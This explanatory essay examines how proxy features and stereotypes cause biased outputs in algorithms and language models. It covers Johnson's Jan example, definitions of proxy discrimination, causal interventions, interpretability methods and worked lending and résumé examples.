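# Proxy features and social stereotypes as causes of biased model outputs

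## Biased transitions, stereotypes and proxies

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer program to treat members of some social groups systematically differently from members of others. The program may be a simple scoring rule or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict text. Often the program's input doesn't state which group a person belongs to. A lender's software may have no field for race and still turn down applicants from certain districts. A model that screens résumés may respond to a first name or a hobby even if the word "woman" never appears.

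Race, sex and age are protected attributes, which are group memberships on which a decision should ordinarily not be based. A proxy is a feature, such as a district, name or hobby, that stands in for a protected attribute, though scholars disagree about what "standing in" requires. A proxy that appears in text, such as a name or a dialect phrase, is a cue.

The problem is older than today's models. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2020) describes how St George's Hospital Medical School used a program for the first screening of applicants. The program was based on a careful analysis of how staff made their choices, and in 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that it unfairly rejected women and people with non-European-sounding names.

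### Three colleagues and Jan

Johnson's main example concerns a person's judgment rather than a computer program's. Jan, an elderly academic, has to join an interview on Zoom. A colleague concludes that Jan is bad with computers and steps in to help. Johnson imagines three different people in the colleague's place.

One colleague openly says that elderly people are bad with computers. He reasons that Jan is elderly and elderly people are bad with computers, so Jan is bad with computers. Another colleague also goes from Jan's age to that conclusion, but without the stereotype as a stated premise. She can't explain why she helped, and she reports believing that the elderly are as good with computers as anyone else. The remaining colleague concludes that Jan is bad with computers because Jan really trusts Fox News, the American news channel, whose median viewer was 65 in 2016. He doesn't consider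 Jan's age, and he may never have noticed that trust in the channel correlates with age.

A transition is a step from information about a person to a conclusion about them. A stereotype is a generalisation that links a social group to a trait, either as a stated belief or only as a pattern in data. A transition is biased if it systematically gives members of a social group the conclusion that a stereotype about the group would give, and all three colleagues make a transition of this kind.

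In the Fox News case, the colleague is systematically biased against the elderly only to the extent that age and trust in Fox News go together among the people he meets. He would draw the same conclusion about a 25-year-old devotee of the channel, but not about an elderly person who can't stand it. Johnson assumes for simplicity that age and trust in the channel match closely, but in real cases someone has to check whether they do.

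Johnson accepts that an unconscious belief about the elderly might fill the gap in the second colleague's reasoning, but denies that we have to assume one, because quite different processes could take her from the same starting point to the same conclusion. Johnson illustrates this with a very short program.

### A program with no stereotype written in it

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples as points. To label a new case, it finds the *k* closest examples and gives the case the label most of them have. Johnson starts with skis and snowboards, plotted by length and width, with *k* set to 5. Four of a new object's five nearest neighbours are snowboards and one is a ski, so the program labels it a snowboard.

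The same program could classify people as good or bad with computers using only their age. Suppose the stored examples of people who are bad with computers cluster at the older end. Most of a new elderly person's five nearest neighbours will then have the label "bad", so the program will give that person the same label.

Nothing in the code states that elderly people are bad with computers. It is the same distance calculation that sorted the snowboards. The generalisation lies entirely in how the examples fall along the line: shuffle their labels at random and the bias disappears, although not a character of the code has changed. (How the examples came to be skewed, through careless sampling, prejudiced labelling or a real pattern in society, is a separate question.)

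Johnson calls biases of this sort truly implicit. The system behaves as if it followed a stereotype rule, but it contains no representation of the rule. In psychology, "implicit bias" usually means that a person holds a stereotype without being conscious of it. The colleague who disavows the stereotype might be biased in either way. If her mind works somewhat like the classifier, comparing Jan with people she has met before, then she doesn't believe the stereotype even unconsciously. Failing to find an explicit stereotype inside a model is therefore weak evidence that its transitions are unbiased.

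The program can imitate the Fox News colleague just as easily. If we plot people by their trust in the channel instead of their age, the program will still be more likely to classify elderly people as bad with computers, even though the data doesn't include age.

Johnson uses "bias" as a neutral term for whatever a system uses to choose between conclusions that fit its evidence equally well. Any system that draws conclusions beyond its evidence needs bias in this sense. For example, the flat image on a human retina fits countless three-dimensional scenes, and the visual system settles on one partly by assuming that light comes from above. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) counts that assumption as a useful bias. Social bias plays the same role in judgments about people. *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (Johnson, 2024) defines it by three features: it responds to evidence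 that leaves the answer open, takes social categories as inputs, and systematically produces stereotypical traits as outputs. The definition doesn't specify which states or processes lead from the inputs to the outputs.

Other philosophers object to this neutral usage. Thomas Kelly holds that a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which makes every bias a fault of some kind. In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), he argues against Johnson that many standard examples of bias are not best understood as responses to open-ended evidence. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker goes further and argues against positing any non-pejorative sense of the word. They may well be right about ordinary English, but the neutral usage suits an investigation better because it lets someone establish that a transition is biased before settling whether it is also inaccurate or wrong.

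### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Removing race from a program's inputs, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, tends to fail as a way to stop the program from treating races differently, because the remaining features contain the same information. A learning program uses whatever predicts its target. Johnson points out that if race predicts the target and a programmer removes it, the next best predictor is a feature that correlates with race, such as zip code where neighbourhoods are racially homogeneous. Sometimes a single feature is enough, such as a name on a résumé, but other cases take a combination, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history.

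Combinations of features are harder to spot as proxies because no single feature looks suspicious. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on some feature. Guessing a person's group from that feature alone is right about 54% of the time. The separation between the groups grows with the square root of the number of independent features, so 100 such features separate them by two standard deviations and raise accuracy to about 84%. With 400, accuracy reaches about 98%. Real features overlap in the information they carry, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice.

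Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested how well language models could guess a candidate's ethnicity and gender from a résumé. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, with no names, and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most members of a class and wrongly includes few others. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, gender F1 was 0.47 both with no additions and with languages alone. It rose to 0.77 once activities were added, then to 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Languages alone were almost enough to identify ethnicity, and without them F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.13.

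An employer could delete the language line, but deleting every activity and hobby would be a much bigger sacrifice. Some proxies also contain information the decision-maker has reason to want, as Johnson notes of publication records in academic hiring.

### Three claims to keep apart

When a feature correlates with a social group and a model's outputs differ between groups, people often run several conclusions together. An investigation has to establish them separately:

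1. The proxy changes the output. Alter Jan's trust in Fox News, leave everything else alone, and the conclusion about Jan's computer skills changes.
2. The proxy does so by carrying a stereotype. The change runs through an association between the elderly and being bad with computers, and not through something else that trust in Fox News happens to indicate.
3. The stereotype is the cause. Of all the links in the chain, from social practices through training texts to the decision, this is the one that deserves the name.

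A model's ability to infer somebody's group doesn't prove any of them. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine language models 620 résumés that all had the same language line and differed only in a passage about community activities and interests. The models named the intended group about 76% of the time when asked for the candidate's background. Yet they gave the same candidates nearly identical scores for a job, with any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The scoring test was not very sensitive, because every candidate was well qualified and most models shortlisted everybody.

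An effect on the output also doesn't show that a stereotype caused it. Tan and colleagues found that their additions shifted hiring outcomes, with résumés typical of Chinese men most often ranked first. But one of the male-coded activities was a robotics club, which a recruiter might reasonably take as a sign of technical interest. The researchers reply that the groups ranked in a similar order whether the occupation was male-dominated, female-dominated or neither. They also found that when the stated language was the only difference, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models they tried, though no job asked for a particular language. These results make it unlikely that job relevance explains the whole gap, but they don't show what the models associated with the language.

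The claim about *the* cause also faces a difficulty that philosophers of discrimination have found in the phrase "because of". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* contrasts two readings. On one, a person suffers a disadvantage because of a trait if the trait was among the decision-maker's motivating reasons. On the other, having the trait need only causally explain the disadvantage, and the usual test is whether the treatment would have been different without the trait. The colleague with the open stereotype fits both readings. The Fox News colleague has no thought about Jan's age, so only the causal reading could apply to him, and the same is true of the nearest-neighbour program.

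### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A minimal graph for the Fox News colleague is age → trust in Fox News → conclusion about computer skills. Trust is a mediator, a variable through which a cause has some or all of its effect. Variables earlier in the chain are upstream of later ones. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes, so adding a point in the middle of an arrow turns a direct cause into a mediated one.

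Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into the variable and leaves the others intact. An intervention that sets X to x is written do(X = x). The probability of an outcome after an intervention, P(Y = y | do(X = x)), can differ a good deal from the probability after observing the same value, P(Y = y | X = x).

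The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that makes her likely both to eat a banana and to get a migraine. Bananas don't cause migraines, but if we see her eating one, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65, compared with 0.12 if we don't, because eating a banana is a sign of the deficiency. If an intervention makes her eat one, the probability is 0.26, the same as if an intervention stops her.

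A proxy can correlate with an outcome without causing it. A correlation between postcode and loan refusals, for example, does not show whether postcode affected the decisions. Intervening is unusually easy with a language model, because an experimenter can edit one word of the input and run the model again. However, changing the name on a résumé does not change the person's race, so the intervention is do(name) rather than do(race).

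### Looking inside a language model

Researchers edit the input to test whether a cue affects the output, and look for mediators inside the model to learn how. The mediator of most interest is an inferred group, an internal representation of group membership that the model forms from cues when the input doesn't state the group. The graph is then cue → inferred group → output.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which processes the list and adds the result to it. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that features correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. For example, "elderly" might be one direction and "French" another. Most of the tools below rely on this correspondence.

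A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them. If a probe can tell from a middle layer whether a text concerns an elderly person, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists the lack of any causal guarantee as the method's main limitation, and the résumé scores above show why this matters.

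Steering and ablation are interventions. Steering adds a direction, such as the "elderly" direction, to the activations while the model runs to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe three ways to do this: replace the activation with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with the activation from a different input. They demonstrate the third on a network that classifies sounds. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced one early module's activation with the one it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed to "vacuum cleaner". This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, but it still relies on assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal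 claims in this field, names one: that the replacement doesn't activate a parallel pathway that would otherwise have stayed inactive.

All this assumes that the researcher knows where to look, and single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to separate these concepts. It converts an activation *x* into a much longer list *h*, computed as h = ReLU(Wx + b), where *W* and *b* are learned numbers and ReLU turns every negative entry into zero. It is trained to reconstruct *x* accurately from *h* while keeping the total size of the entries in *h* small, so that most of them are zero for any given text. Each entry is called a feature, and with luck it responds to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of old age. A researcher can then ablate the feature or steer with it.

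Cirillo and colleagues warn that the list of features may not contain the concept a researcher is looking for. Even a feature that tracks the concept may have little effect when someone adjusts it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents carry out this kind of research. Several agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features steered the model reliably.

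## When a feature counts as a proxy for a social group

Trust in Fox News correlates with age among the people Jan's colleague meets, and relying on it leads him to a conclusion that fits a stereotype about the elderly. Scholars have proposed definitions of "proxy" that conflict on whether this makes trust in Fox News a proxy for age. An investigator has to choose a definition before running any test, because one requires a regression, another an experiment, and the others the records of a legislature or the history of a neighbourhood.

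Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, follows Johnson in separating two problems. The practical problem is that deleting revealing features doesn't work. The conceptual problem, which Johnson calls the hard proxy problem, is what makes a feature a proxy for a protected attribute.

Whether a feature counts as a proxy matters legally. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently based on a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others. Disparate treatment is much harder to justify, and Hellman argues that anyone who uses a proxy for race should have to meet that heavier burden. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, think that this kind of two-way division is too coarse and that some algorithmic discrimination by proxy belongs in neither category.

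Let S be the protected attribute, P the feature that may be a proxy for it, Y the outcome a model is meant to predict (such as loan repayment), and R the model's output.

### Three test cases

Hellman compares the definitions on three cases:

- The support group: the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information. The insurer's algorithm sets prices partly by whether an applicant belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Here S is genetic predisposition.
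- Unintentional redlining: a bank's algorithm has never had any data on race. It uses zip code to predict repayment, and it turns down Black and Latino applicants disproportionately. (Redlining was the practice of refusing to serve predominantly African American areas.)
- The veterans' preference: Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. The US Supreme Court ruled on it in 1979, when women could not hold most military positions and 97.7% of veterans were men.

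### Predictive power that comes from the group

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) define proxy discrimination as a type of disparate impact. A rule that disproportionately harms a protected group qualifies only if its usefulness to the decision-maker comes at least partly from that disparity. This condition is met when the decision-maker wants to harm the group. It is also met without that intent if group membership helps predict the outcome and no permitted data captures the same information more directly.

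The support group is adapted from an example by Prince and Schwarcz, in which a Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. They conclude that the insurer is using membership as a proxy for genetic predisposition but probably not for race, even if African Americans end up paying more. They test this by controlling for each attribute. Membership would probably stop predicting claims among applicants with the same genetic predisposition, but would probably predict them as well as before among applicants of the same race. A feature P loses all its power to predict an outcome Y once we control for an attribute S when Pr(Y | P, S) = Pr(Y | S), where Pr is probability.

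Redlining is a harder case. Whether zip code counts as a proxy for race depends on the words "at least in part" in Prince and Schwarcz's account. Hellman reads the account as requiring that P predict Y *only* because it correlates with S. On that reading, zip code is not a proxy, because it also tracks wealth and income and would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. But Prince and Schwarcz's wording requires only that the correlation with S explain part of P's predictive power. Suppose 94% of borrowers repay in one zip code and 84% in another, while among borrowers of the same race the gap is 7 points. The other 3 points come from the difference in racial make-up, so zip code is a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's wording but not under Hellman's reading.

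Under the weaker wording, an investigator has to say how much of a feature's predictive power must come from race, because almost any feature that correlates with race will owe at least a small part of its predictive power to race. Prince (2020) leaves out both qualifiers in the slide presentation *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, describing the feature's predictive power as arising from its correlation with the prohibited characteristic. For example, an insurer might predict car claims from whether someone shops at a men's clothing store.

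Whether a feature counts as a proxy can also depend on the model's other inputs. If the bank adds good data on income and wealth, and these capture everything that race was helping to predict, zip code's correlation with race no longer makes it useful for prediction.

The veterans' preference probably isn't proxy discrimination on this account, because a legislature that wants to reward veterans finds veteran status useful whatever the veterans' sex. That would change if some legislators also valued keeping women out.

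### Setting the proxy by intervention

Controlling for S describes patterns in existing data, but different causal graphs can produce exactly the same data. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) use this fact in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* to prove that no purely statistical criterion can determine in general whether a protected attribute influences a prediction by an illegitimate route.

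They therefore define proxy discrimination by an intervention. A model exhibits no proxy discrimination based on P if, for all values p and p′,

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)).

This condition means that the distribution of outputs stays the same whether everyone's proxy P is set to one value or another. The intervention is on P rather than the social group S because nobody can run a trial that assigns people a race or a gender, and it is hard to say what such an intervention would be. Whether race can be a cause at all is also disputed. Names are easier to intervene on. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* uses a person's name as its example of a proxy for gender, since parents often choose a name on the basis of gender.

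Formally, a feature P is a proxy for S if it is causally downstream of S and the investigator chooses to label it a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues have in mind an observable quantity that correlates significantly with S and, in the investigator's view, should not affect the prediction.

An investigator can also give a downstream variable the opposite label and call it resolving, which means that S influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate this with admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower acceptance rate than men across the college because they applied to more competitive departments, but a slightly higher rate after adjusting for department. Calculation can't settle whether department choice is resolving. Someone who accepts the label will see no discrimination in these figures, but someone who thinks discrimination steers women's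 choice of department could reject it.

All three test cases are proxy discrimination under this definition, provided the investigator labels the feature a proxy. Changing group membership changes the price, changing zip code changes the credit score, and changing veteran status changes an applicant's place in the queue for a job. But anyone who thinks veterans have earned their preference will call veteran status a resolving variable instead.

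It is tempting to equate the definition with editing one word of an input and running the model again. The two can come apart, as a simplified version of Kilbertus and colleagues' linear example shows. Let P be 1 if a person's name is typical of a minority and 0 otherwise. Let X be years of experience, and suppose that past employers were slower to hire people with such names, so that the name costs half a year:

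X = cS − 0.5P + N

R = uP + 4X

Here *c* is the effect of group membership on experience by other routes, *N* stands for everything else that affects experience, and *u* is the weight the model gives directly to the name. Setting P to *p* and substituting gives

R = (u − 2)p + 4(cS + N).

The output is independent of *p* only when u = 2, meaning that the model adds two points for a minority name. This avoids proxy discrimination by offsetting the two points that having a minority name takes off the score through lost experience. A model that ignores names (u = 0) leaves that reduction in place, so it exhibits proxy discrimination.

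Editing the name on a finished résumé without changing the experience reverses the results. The output of the model that ignores names stays the same, while the output of the model that compensates shifts by two points. This edit measures only the direct weight *u*, but the definition also counts the name's effects on the rest of the person's record. The two tests agree when P has no effect on the other features. Kilbertus and colleagues prove a related result, that leaving the proxy out of the inputs is enough to avoid proxy discrimination if no causal path runs from the proxy to another feature.

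The term 4cS remains for every value of *u*. A model can pass the test and still give one group lower scores based on features other than the name.

### The intentions of the decision-maker

The Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the case about the veterans' preference. It held that the preference would count as disparate treatment of women only if the legislature had adopted it "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its adverse effect on them. Hellman generalizes the theory behind the ruling as the claim that P is a proxy for S only if someone selects P because of its correlation with S.

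On this account, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it in order to reach the protected attribute. Veteran status was therefore not a proxy for sex, even though the legislature knew whom its rule would leave out. The support group and the zip code aren't proxies either, since nobody chose them for that purpose. Hellman points out that machine learning would contain almost no proxies on this account, unless a person deliberately directed a program to use them.

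US law hasn't settled whether intention is also sufficient. Suppose a university gives preference to applicants whose parents didn't go to college, partly to admit more students from racial minorities. A July 2025 memorandum from the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, treats such neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if the university designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. Legal scholars disagree about whether the Constitution forbids this.

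Evidence of intention has to come from people, through emails, design documents or testimony. No amount of testing the model's outputs can supply it.

### Johnson's historical account

In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Johnson asks what it would mean for an algorithm with access only to neutral-looking features to make decisions *on the basis of* a protected attribute. She rejects both intention and correlation as the basis of proxy use.

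Theories based on intention are too strict because they require the decision-maker to have aims. A lending program has none, so it could never use a proxy of its own accord, yet it seems to be doing something that concerns race when it turns down applicants from one historically segregated district after another. Theories based on correlation are too permissive, since features correlate with social groups for many reasons, some accidental, and correlation alone doesn't make a decision about the group.

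Johnson counts a feature as a proxy for a social group when discrimination against that group explains why the feature picks out the people it does. In the formulation that Hellman quotes, the feature must pick them out because of "a causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against the group's members.

The article's subtitle, which describes proxies as things that "aren't intentional; they're intentional", puns on two senses of the word. In everyday English "intentional" means deliberate, while in philosophy it means being about something, as a belief or a sentence is. Johnson holds that proxies need not be deliberate and that they can be *about* a protected group.

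On Johnson's account, a feature is about a group because of its history, much as a photograph is of a particular person because she stood in front of the camera. The photograph may look equally like her identical twin, so resemblance doesn't settle which of them it shows. It also remains a picture of her even if she later changes so much that it no longer looks like her.

On Johnson's account, a feature can be a proxy for a social group even if the two are not currently correlated. Johnson calls the focus on correlation a "red herring". Suppose a city once confined a minority to a single district and withheld investment from it, and residents have had trouble repaying loans ever since. Over the decades people move, until the district has the same racial mix as the rest of the city. A bank that refuses loans there no longer turns down minority applicants at a higher rate, but past discrimination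 still explains why it refuses these particular people, so the district is still a proxy for race on this account.

Hellman had earlier proposed, and then criticised, a view similar to Johnson's, on which a feature P is a proxy for a social group S if the two correlate and a history of injustice explains the correlation. The two accounts agree about an ordinary segregated zip code but disagree about a district whose population has changed. Hellman's earlier version gives the more natural verdict on that district if the concept is meant to identify who is being harmed now, while Johnson's works better if it is meant to identify decisions that perpetuate a past injustice, whoever is harmed.

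Johnson distinguishes two ways in which an algorithm can reason with proxies. In one, the proxies themselves are about the protected group because of their history, and the algorithm needn't represent the group at all. A lending rule that uses only zip codes could work this way. In the other, the algorithm explicitly represents the protected attribute, which it has inferred from its input features. Johnson regards this as ordinary discrimination, much as if someone had entered the person's race directly. A language model that infers a person's group from their name and then acts on it would be an example. Researchers can probe a model for an inferred group, but not for a proxy's history, which lies outside the model.

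### The verdicts compared

The table sets out the results, with the changed district added as a fourth case.

| Case and protected attribute | Prince and Schwarcz | Kilbertus and colleagues | *Feeney* | Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support group (genetic predisposition) | Proxy | Proxy, if labelled as one | Not a proxy | Probably not a proxy |
| Unintentional redlining (race) | Proxy if part of zip code's usefulness comes from race | Proxy, if labelled as one | Not a proxy | Proxy |
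| Veterans' preference (sex) | Probably not a proxy | Proxy, if labelled as one | Not a proxy | Proxy |
| Changed district (race) | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Proxy |

No two accounts agree on every case. Johnson's account counts veteran status as a proxy for being male, because the exclusion of women from military posts explains why a preference for veterans selects almost only men. The account has trouble with the support group for people with a genetic disease because, as Hellman observes, they would seek each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

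Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the changed district isn't a proxy because the bank's rule has no disparate impact. It can't be labeled a proxy under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition either, because a person's race no longer influences where they live.

In Jan's case, trust in Fox News is not a proxy for age on Johnson's 2025 account unless discrimination against the elderly explains why the channel's viewers are old. The colleague's transition is still biased, so a transition can be biased without involving a proxy in this stricter sense.

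### Can anyone show that one account is right?

Hellman thinks we have no criterion for choosing among these accounts as descriptions. Each matches some way people use the word "proxy", and a proxy is a concept we use to understand the world rather than a thing in the world that a definition could get right or wrong.

Hellman also criticises Johnson's argument for her own definition. Johnson tests definitions on examples, and she assumes that if a use of a feature "feels morally dubious", it must have a robust explanatory connection to the protected group. She admits that this heuristic isn't infallible. Hellman replies that if we choose examples by our moral discomfort, the resulting theory may describe when we *should treat* P like S, rather than when P is in fact about S.

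Johnson could answer that intuitions are her evidence and not part of her definition, just as a bad smell is a sign that meat is unsafe but bacteria are what make it unsafe. She could add that people using a word in different ways doesn't show that every usage is equally good. Biologists, for example, had reasons to stop calling whales fish. Her reason for preferring her own usage would be that an account of proxies has to explain how a decision can be made on the basis of race when race isn't an input, and correlation doesn't explain that.

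This is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the support group example harder for her to explain. Charging people more because they joined a support group for people with a genetic disease feels dubious to many of us, so by her own heuristic membership should be robustly connected to the protected attribute, and discrimination doesn't seem to provide that connection. She might reply that the algorithm has inferred the applicants' genetic risk and represents it explicitly, which would make this ordinary discrimination. That may be true of a large model, but not of a simple rule that adds a surcharge for membership.

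The word "discrimination" in her definition also causes trouble. Wellesley is a women's college, so a degree from Wellesley picks out women because of an admissions policy that treats the sexes differently. If any such policy counts as discrimination, the degree is a proxy for sex. If only wrongful policies count, we have to decide whether women's colleges are wrongful before we can say whether the degree is a proxy for sex, and the definition is no longer purely descriptive.

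Hellman proposes making the moral judgment explicit and counting P as a proxy for S when we should treat the use of P as if it were the use of S. Using a proxy isn't always wrong, because even the use of race is sometimes justifiable. Whether P counts as a proxy depends on the practice in question. When a club member appoints someone to vote for her, for example, the appointment makes that person her proxy whether or not their opinions correlate, because voting is an exercise of the member's own authority.

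Hellman says that deciding when the use of a proxy counts as discrimination requires settling two questions. The first is whether "because of" refers to the decision-maker's own reasons or to causes. If discrimination requires reasons, only the intentional account of proxies is viable, but the statistical and historical accounts are viable too if causes are enough. The second question, which is at least as controversial, is why the law protects some attributes and not others.

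Hellman is right that the dictionary definition of "proxy" doesn't settle which account is correct. This is less of a problem for an investigator than it sounds, because the accounts differ in more than how they define the word.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, breaks earlier definitions into a small set of relationships involving a feature P and a sensitive attribute S. Capacity is how accurately P can recreate S. Proxy use means that P helps to produce the model's output. Bottom-line impact means that the outputs are associated with S. Tschantz also describes how these relationships are connected. For example, use is "capacity induced" when the model uses P because P is associated with S.

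Under this scheme, Kilbertus and colleagues require both capacity and use. So do Datta and colleagues, who define proxy use as association with the group plus influence on the output. Prince and Schwarcz require capacity-induced use, meaning that the feature is used because of its association with the group. Tschantz concludes that the term "proxy discrimination" has no single clear definition and covers several related concerns.

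Some of the disagreement is only about the word "proxy". Tschantz gives two example sentences: "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first may mean only that zip code has the capacity to serve as a proxy, while the second also requires that the model use it as one. People can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether capacity alone makes a feature a proxy. Tschantz warns that capacity is easy to find, so an auditor who relied on it could go "proxy fishing" and label a great many features as proxies.

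Other disagreements concern why a model came to use a feature. Imagine two lending models with identical outputs for every applicant. One learned to use zip code because it tracked income, and the other because it tracked race. Their outputs also match under every intervention on their inputs, so Kilbertus and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish them, but Prince and Schwarcz's does.

A researcher could tell such models apart by retraining each on data in which zip code no longer correlates with race and seeing which of them stops using it. Tschantz explains that giving the program race as an extra input and checking whether it drops zip code is not an equivalent test, because some learning methods try to use every feature that correlates with the outcome. They would keep zip code alongside race even if zip code were useful only because of its link with race.

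Johnson's account includes how P came to pick out the people it does, which Tschantz's scheme leaves out. Two cities could have the same map of race, income and default today, one because of past exclusion and the other because of recent voluntary migration. Every test on the model and its data would give the same result in both cities.

### Matching the definition to the question

An auditor testing whether a feature affects a model's decisions needs Kilbertus and colleagues' definition or, if only the direct effect matters, the narrower test of editing the input. The narrower test is usually the practical one for a language model, because the auditor can change the text but not the applicant's life. The auditor also has to say which features count as proxies and which as resolving, and defend the choice.

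Prince and Schwarcz's definition is the one to use when the question is whether a feature is useful to the model only because it tracks the group. Applying it requires data on real outcomes and on people's group membership, and companies often lack the group data. Anyone reporting the test should give the share of predictive power that disappears after controlling for the group, because the same figures can meet a standard of "at least in part" and fail a standard of "only".

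*Feeney* is the right standard for determining whether somebody chose the feature in order to exclude a group. Johnson's account works for determining whether a decision passes on the effects of earlier discrimination, and applying it requires knowledge of history as well as programming. A regulator deciding whether to treat postcode like race must answer Hellman's question, and can use any of these findings as evidence without being bound by them.

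None of the four definitions in the table mentions a stereotype. Redlining of African American districts, which bankers chose in order to exclude the residents, satisfies all four. It would still satisfy them if the bankers had acted only out of hostility and had no belief about whether the residents repaid their loans.

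## Drawing the causal chain and listing the features that could carry it

A proxy can lower someone's score for reasons that have nothing to do with a stereotype. An investigator who suspects a stereotype should therefore draw separate causal graphs for that explanation and each alternative, then look for where their predictions differ.

### A lender and one district

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay. The applicants come from two groups of equal size, and 80% of group 1 but only 20% of group 0 live in district D. The application form gives the district and says nothing about the group. The model's prediction is

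R = 0.70 − 0.30D,

where D is 1 for residents of the district and 0 for everyone else. It therefore gives residents a 40% chance of repaying and other people a 70% chance. The true difference is only 0.10: 60% of residents repay and 70% of other applicants do, whichever group they belong to.

The average prediction is 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.46 for group 1 and 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.64 for group 0. The gap is 0.18, which is the model's weight on the district (0.30) times the difference in how often the groups live there (0.60). A model that gave the district its true weight of 0.10 would still produce a gap of 0.06, so the evidence justifies 0.06 of the gap and the other 0.12 is excess. In a real case, the investigator doesn't know the true weight and has to estimate it separately.

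"Warranted" here means only that the district's predictive value supports this much reliance. A lender might still have good reasons, or a legal duty, to ignore the district.

The graph needs separate points for actual repayment (Y) and the model's prediction (R), which are easy to confuse. The same goes for the group a person belongs to (S) and the group the model infers (G). There is no arrow from S to R, because the model never receives the group. Any effect of group membership on the prediction must pass through something on the form, here along the path S → D → R.

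Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out an effect, whereas drawing the arrow still allows the effect to be zero.

### Four explanations for the same drop

Residents of D score 0.30 lower than other applicants. At least four graphs could explain why:

- The model infers the group and applies a stereotype (district → inferred group → prediction). It treats an address in D as a sign that the applicant belongs to group 1, and it associates group 1 with default.
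- The district carries relevant information (district → repayment, and district → prediction). Perhaps the main employer in D has closed and its residents are short of money. A model that has learned this pattern can lower its predictions without using the group.
- The model misreads the format (district's label → prediction). Suppose the form numbers the districts from 1 to 9 and D is number 9. A model that takes the number for a risk grade will mark residents down whatever the place is like.
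- The district and repayment share a cause (district ← income → repayment). People with low incomes live in D because rents are low there, and they would have just as much trouble repaying if they lived somewhere else.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different results. If the model infers the group, other cues to the same group, such as names, should also lower the model's prediction. If it uses relevant information correctly, the drop should match the real difference, but the drop of 0.30 does not. If it misreads the format, renumbering the districts should change the drop. If the district stands in for income, the drop should shrink once the form states the applicant's income.

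The shared cause can mislead in two ways. If the form leaves out income, the district helps predict repayment, even though moving house would not improve a borrower's finances. If the form includes income, residents of D may get lower predictions on average even from a model that ignores the district.

There is good evidence for the format explanation. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had four language models choose which of two simulated patients should get priority. Some fields in the patients' records differed between two hidden groups but had no bearing on medical risk, which a model could have learned from the eighty labelled examples in the prompt. Wu and Xiao divided each of these fields into four categories, shown either as levels 1 to 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes. They then gave one patient the values that patient would have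 had in the other group.

This change moved the probability that Qwen3.7-max would choose the patient by 26.8 percentage points when the display used levels and by 10.1 points when it used codes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 8.6 and −1.5 points. GPT-5.6 Terra showed a smaller difference in the same direction, while the difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash could be due to chance. Both displays contained the same information, so the display itself must account for the difference. A model that treats a higher number as greater need will favour one group even if it doesn't represent the groups at all.

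### Total, direct, indirect and spurious effects

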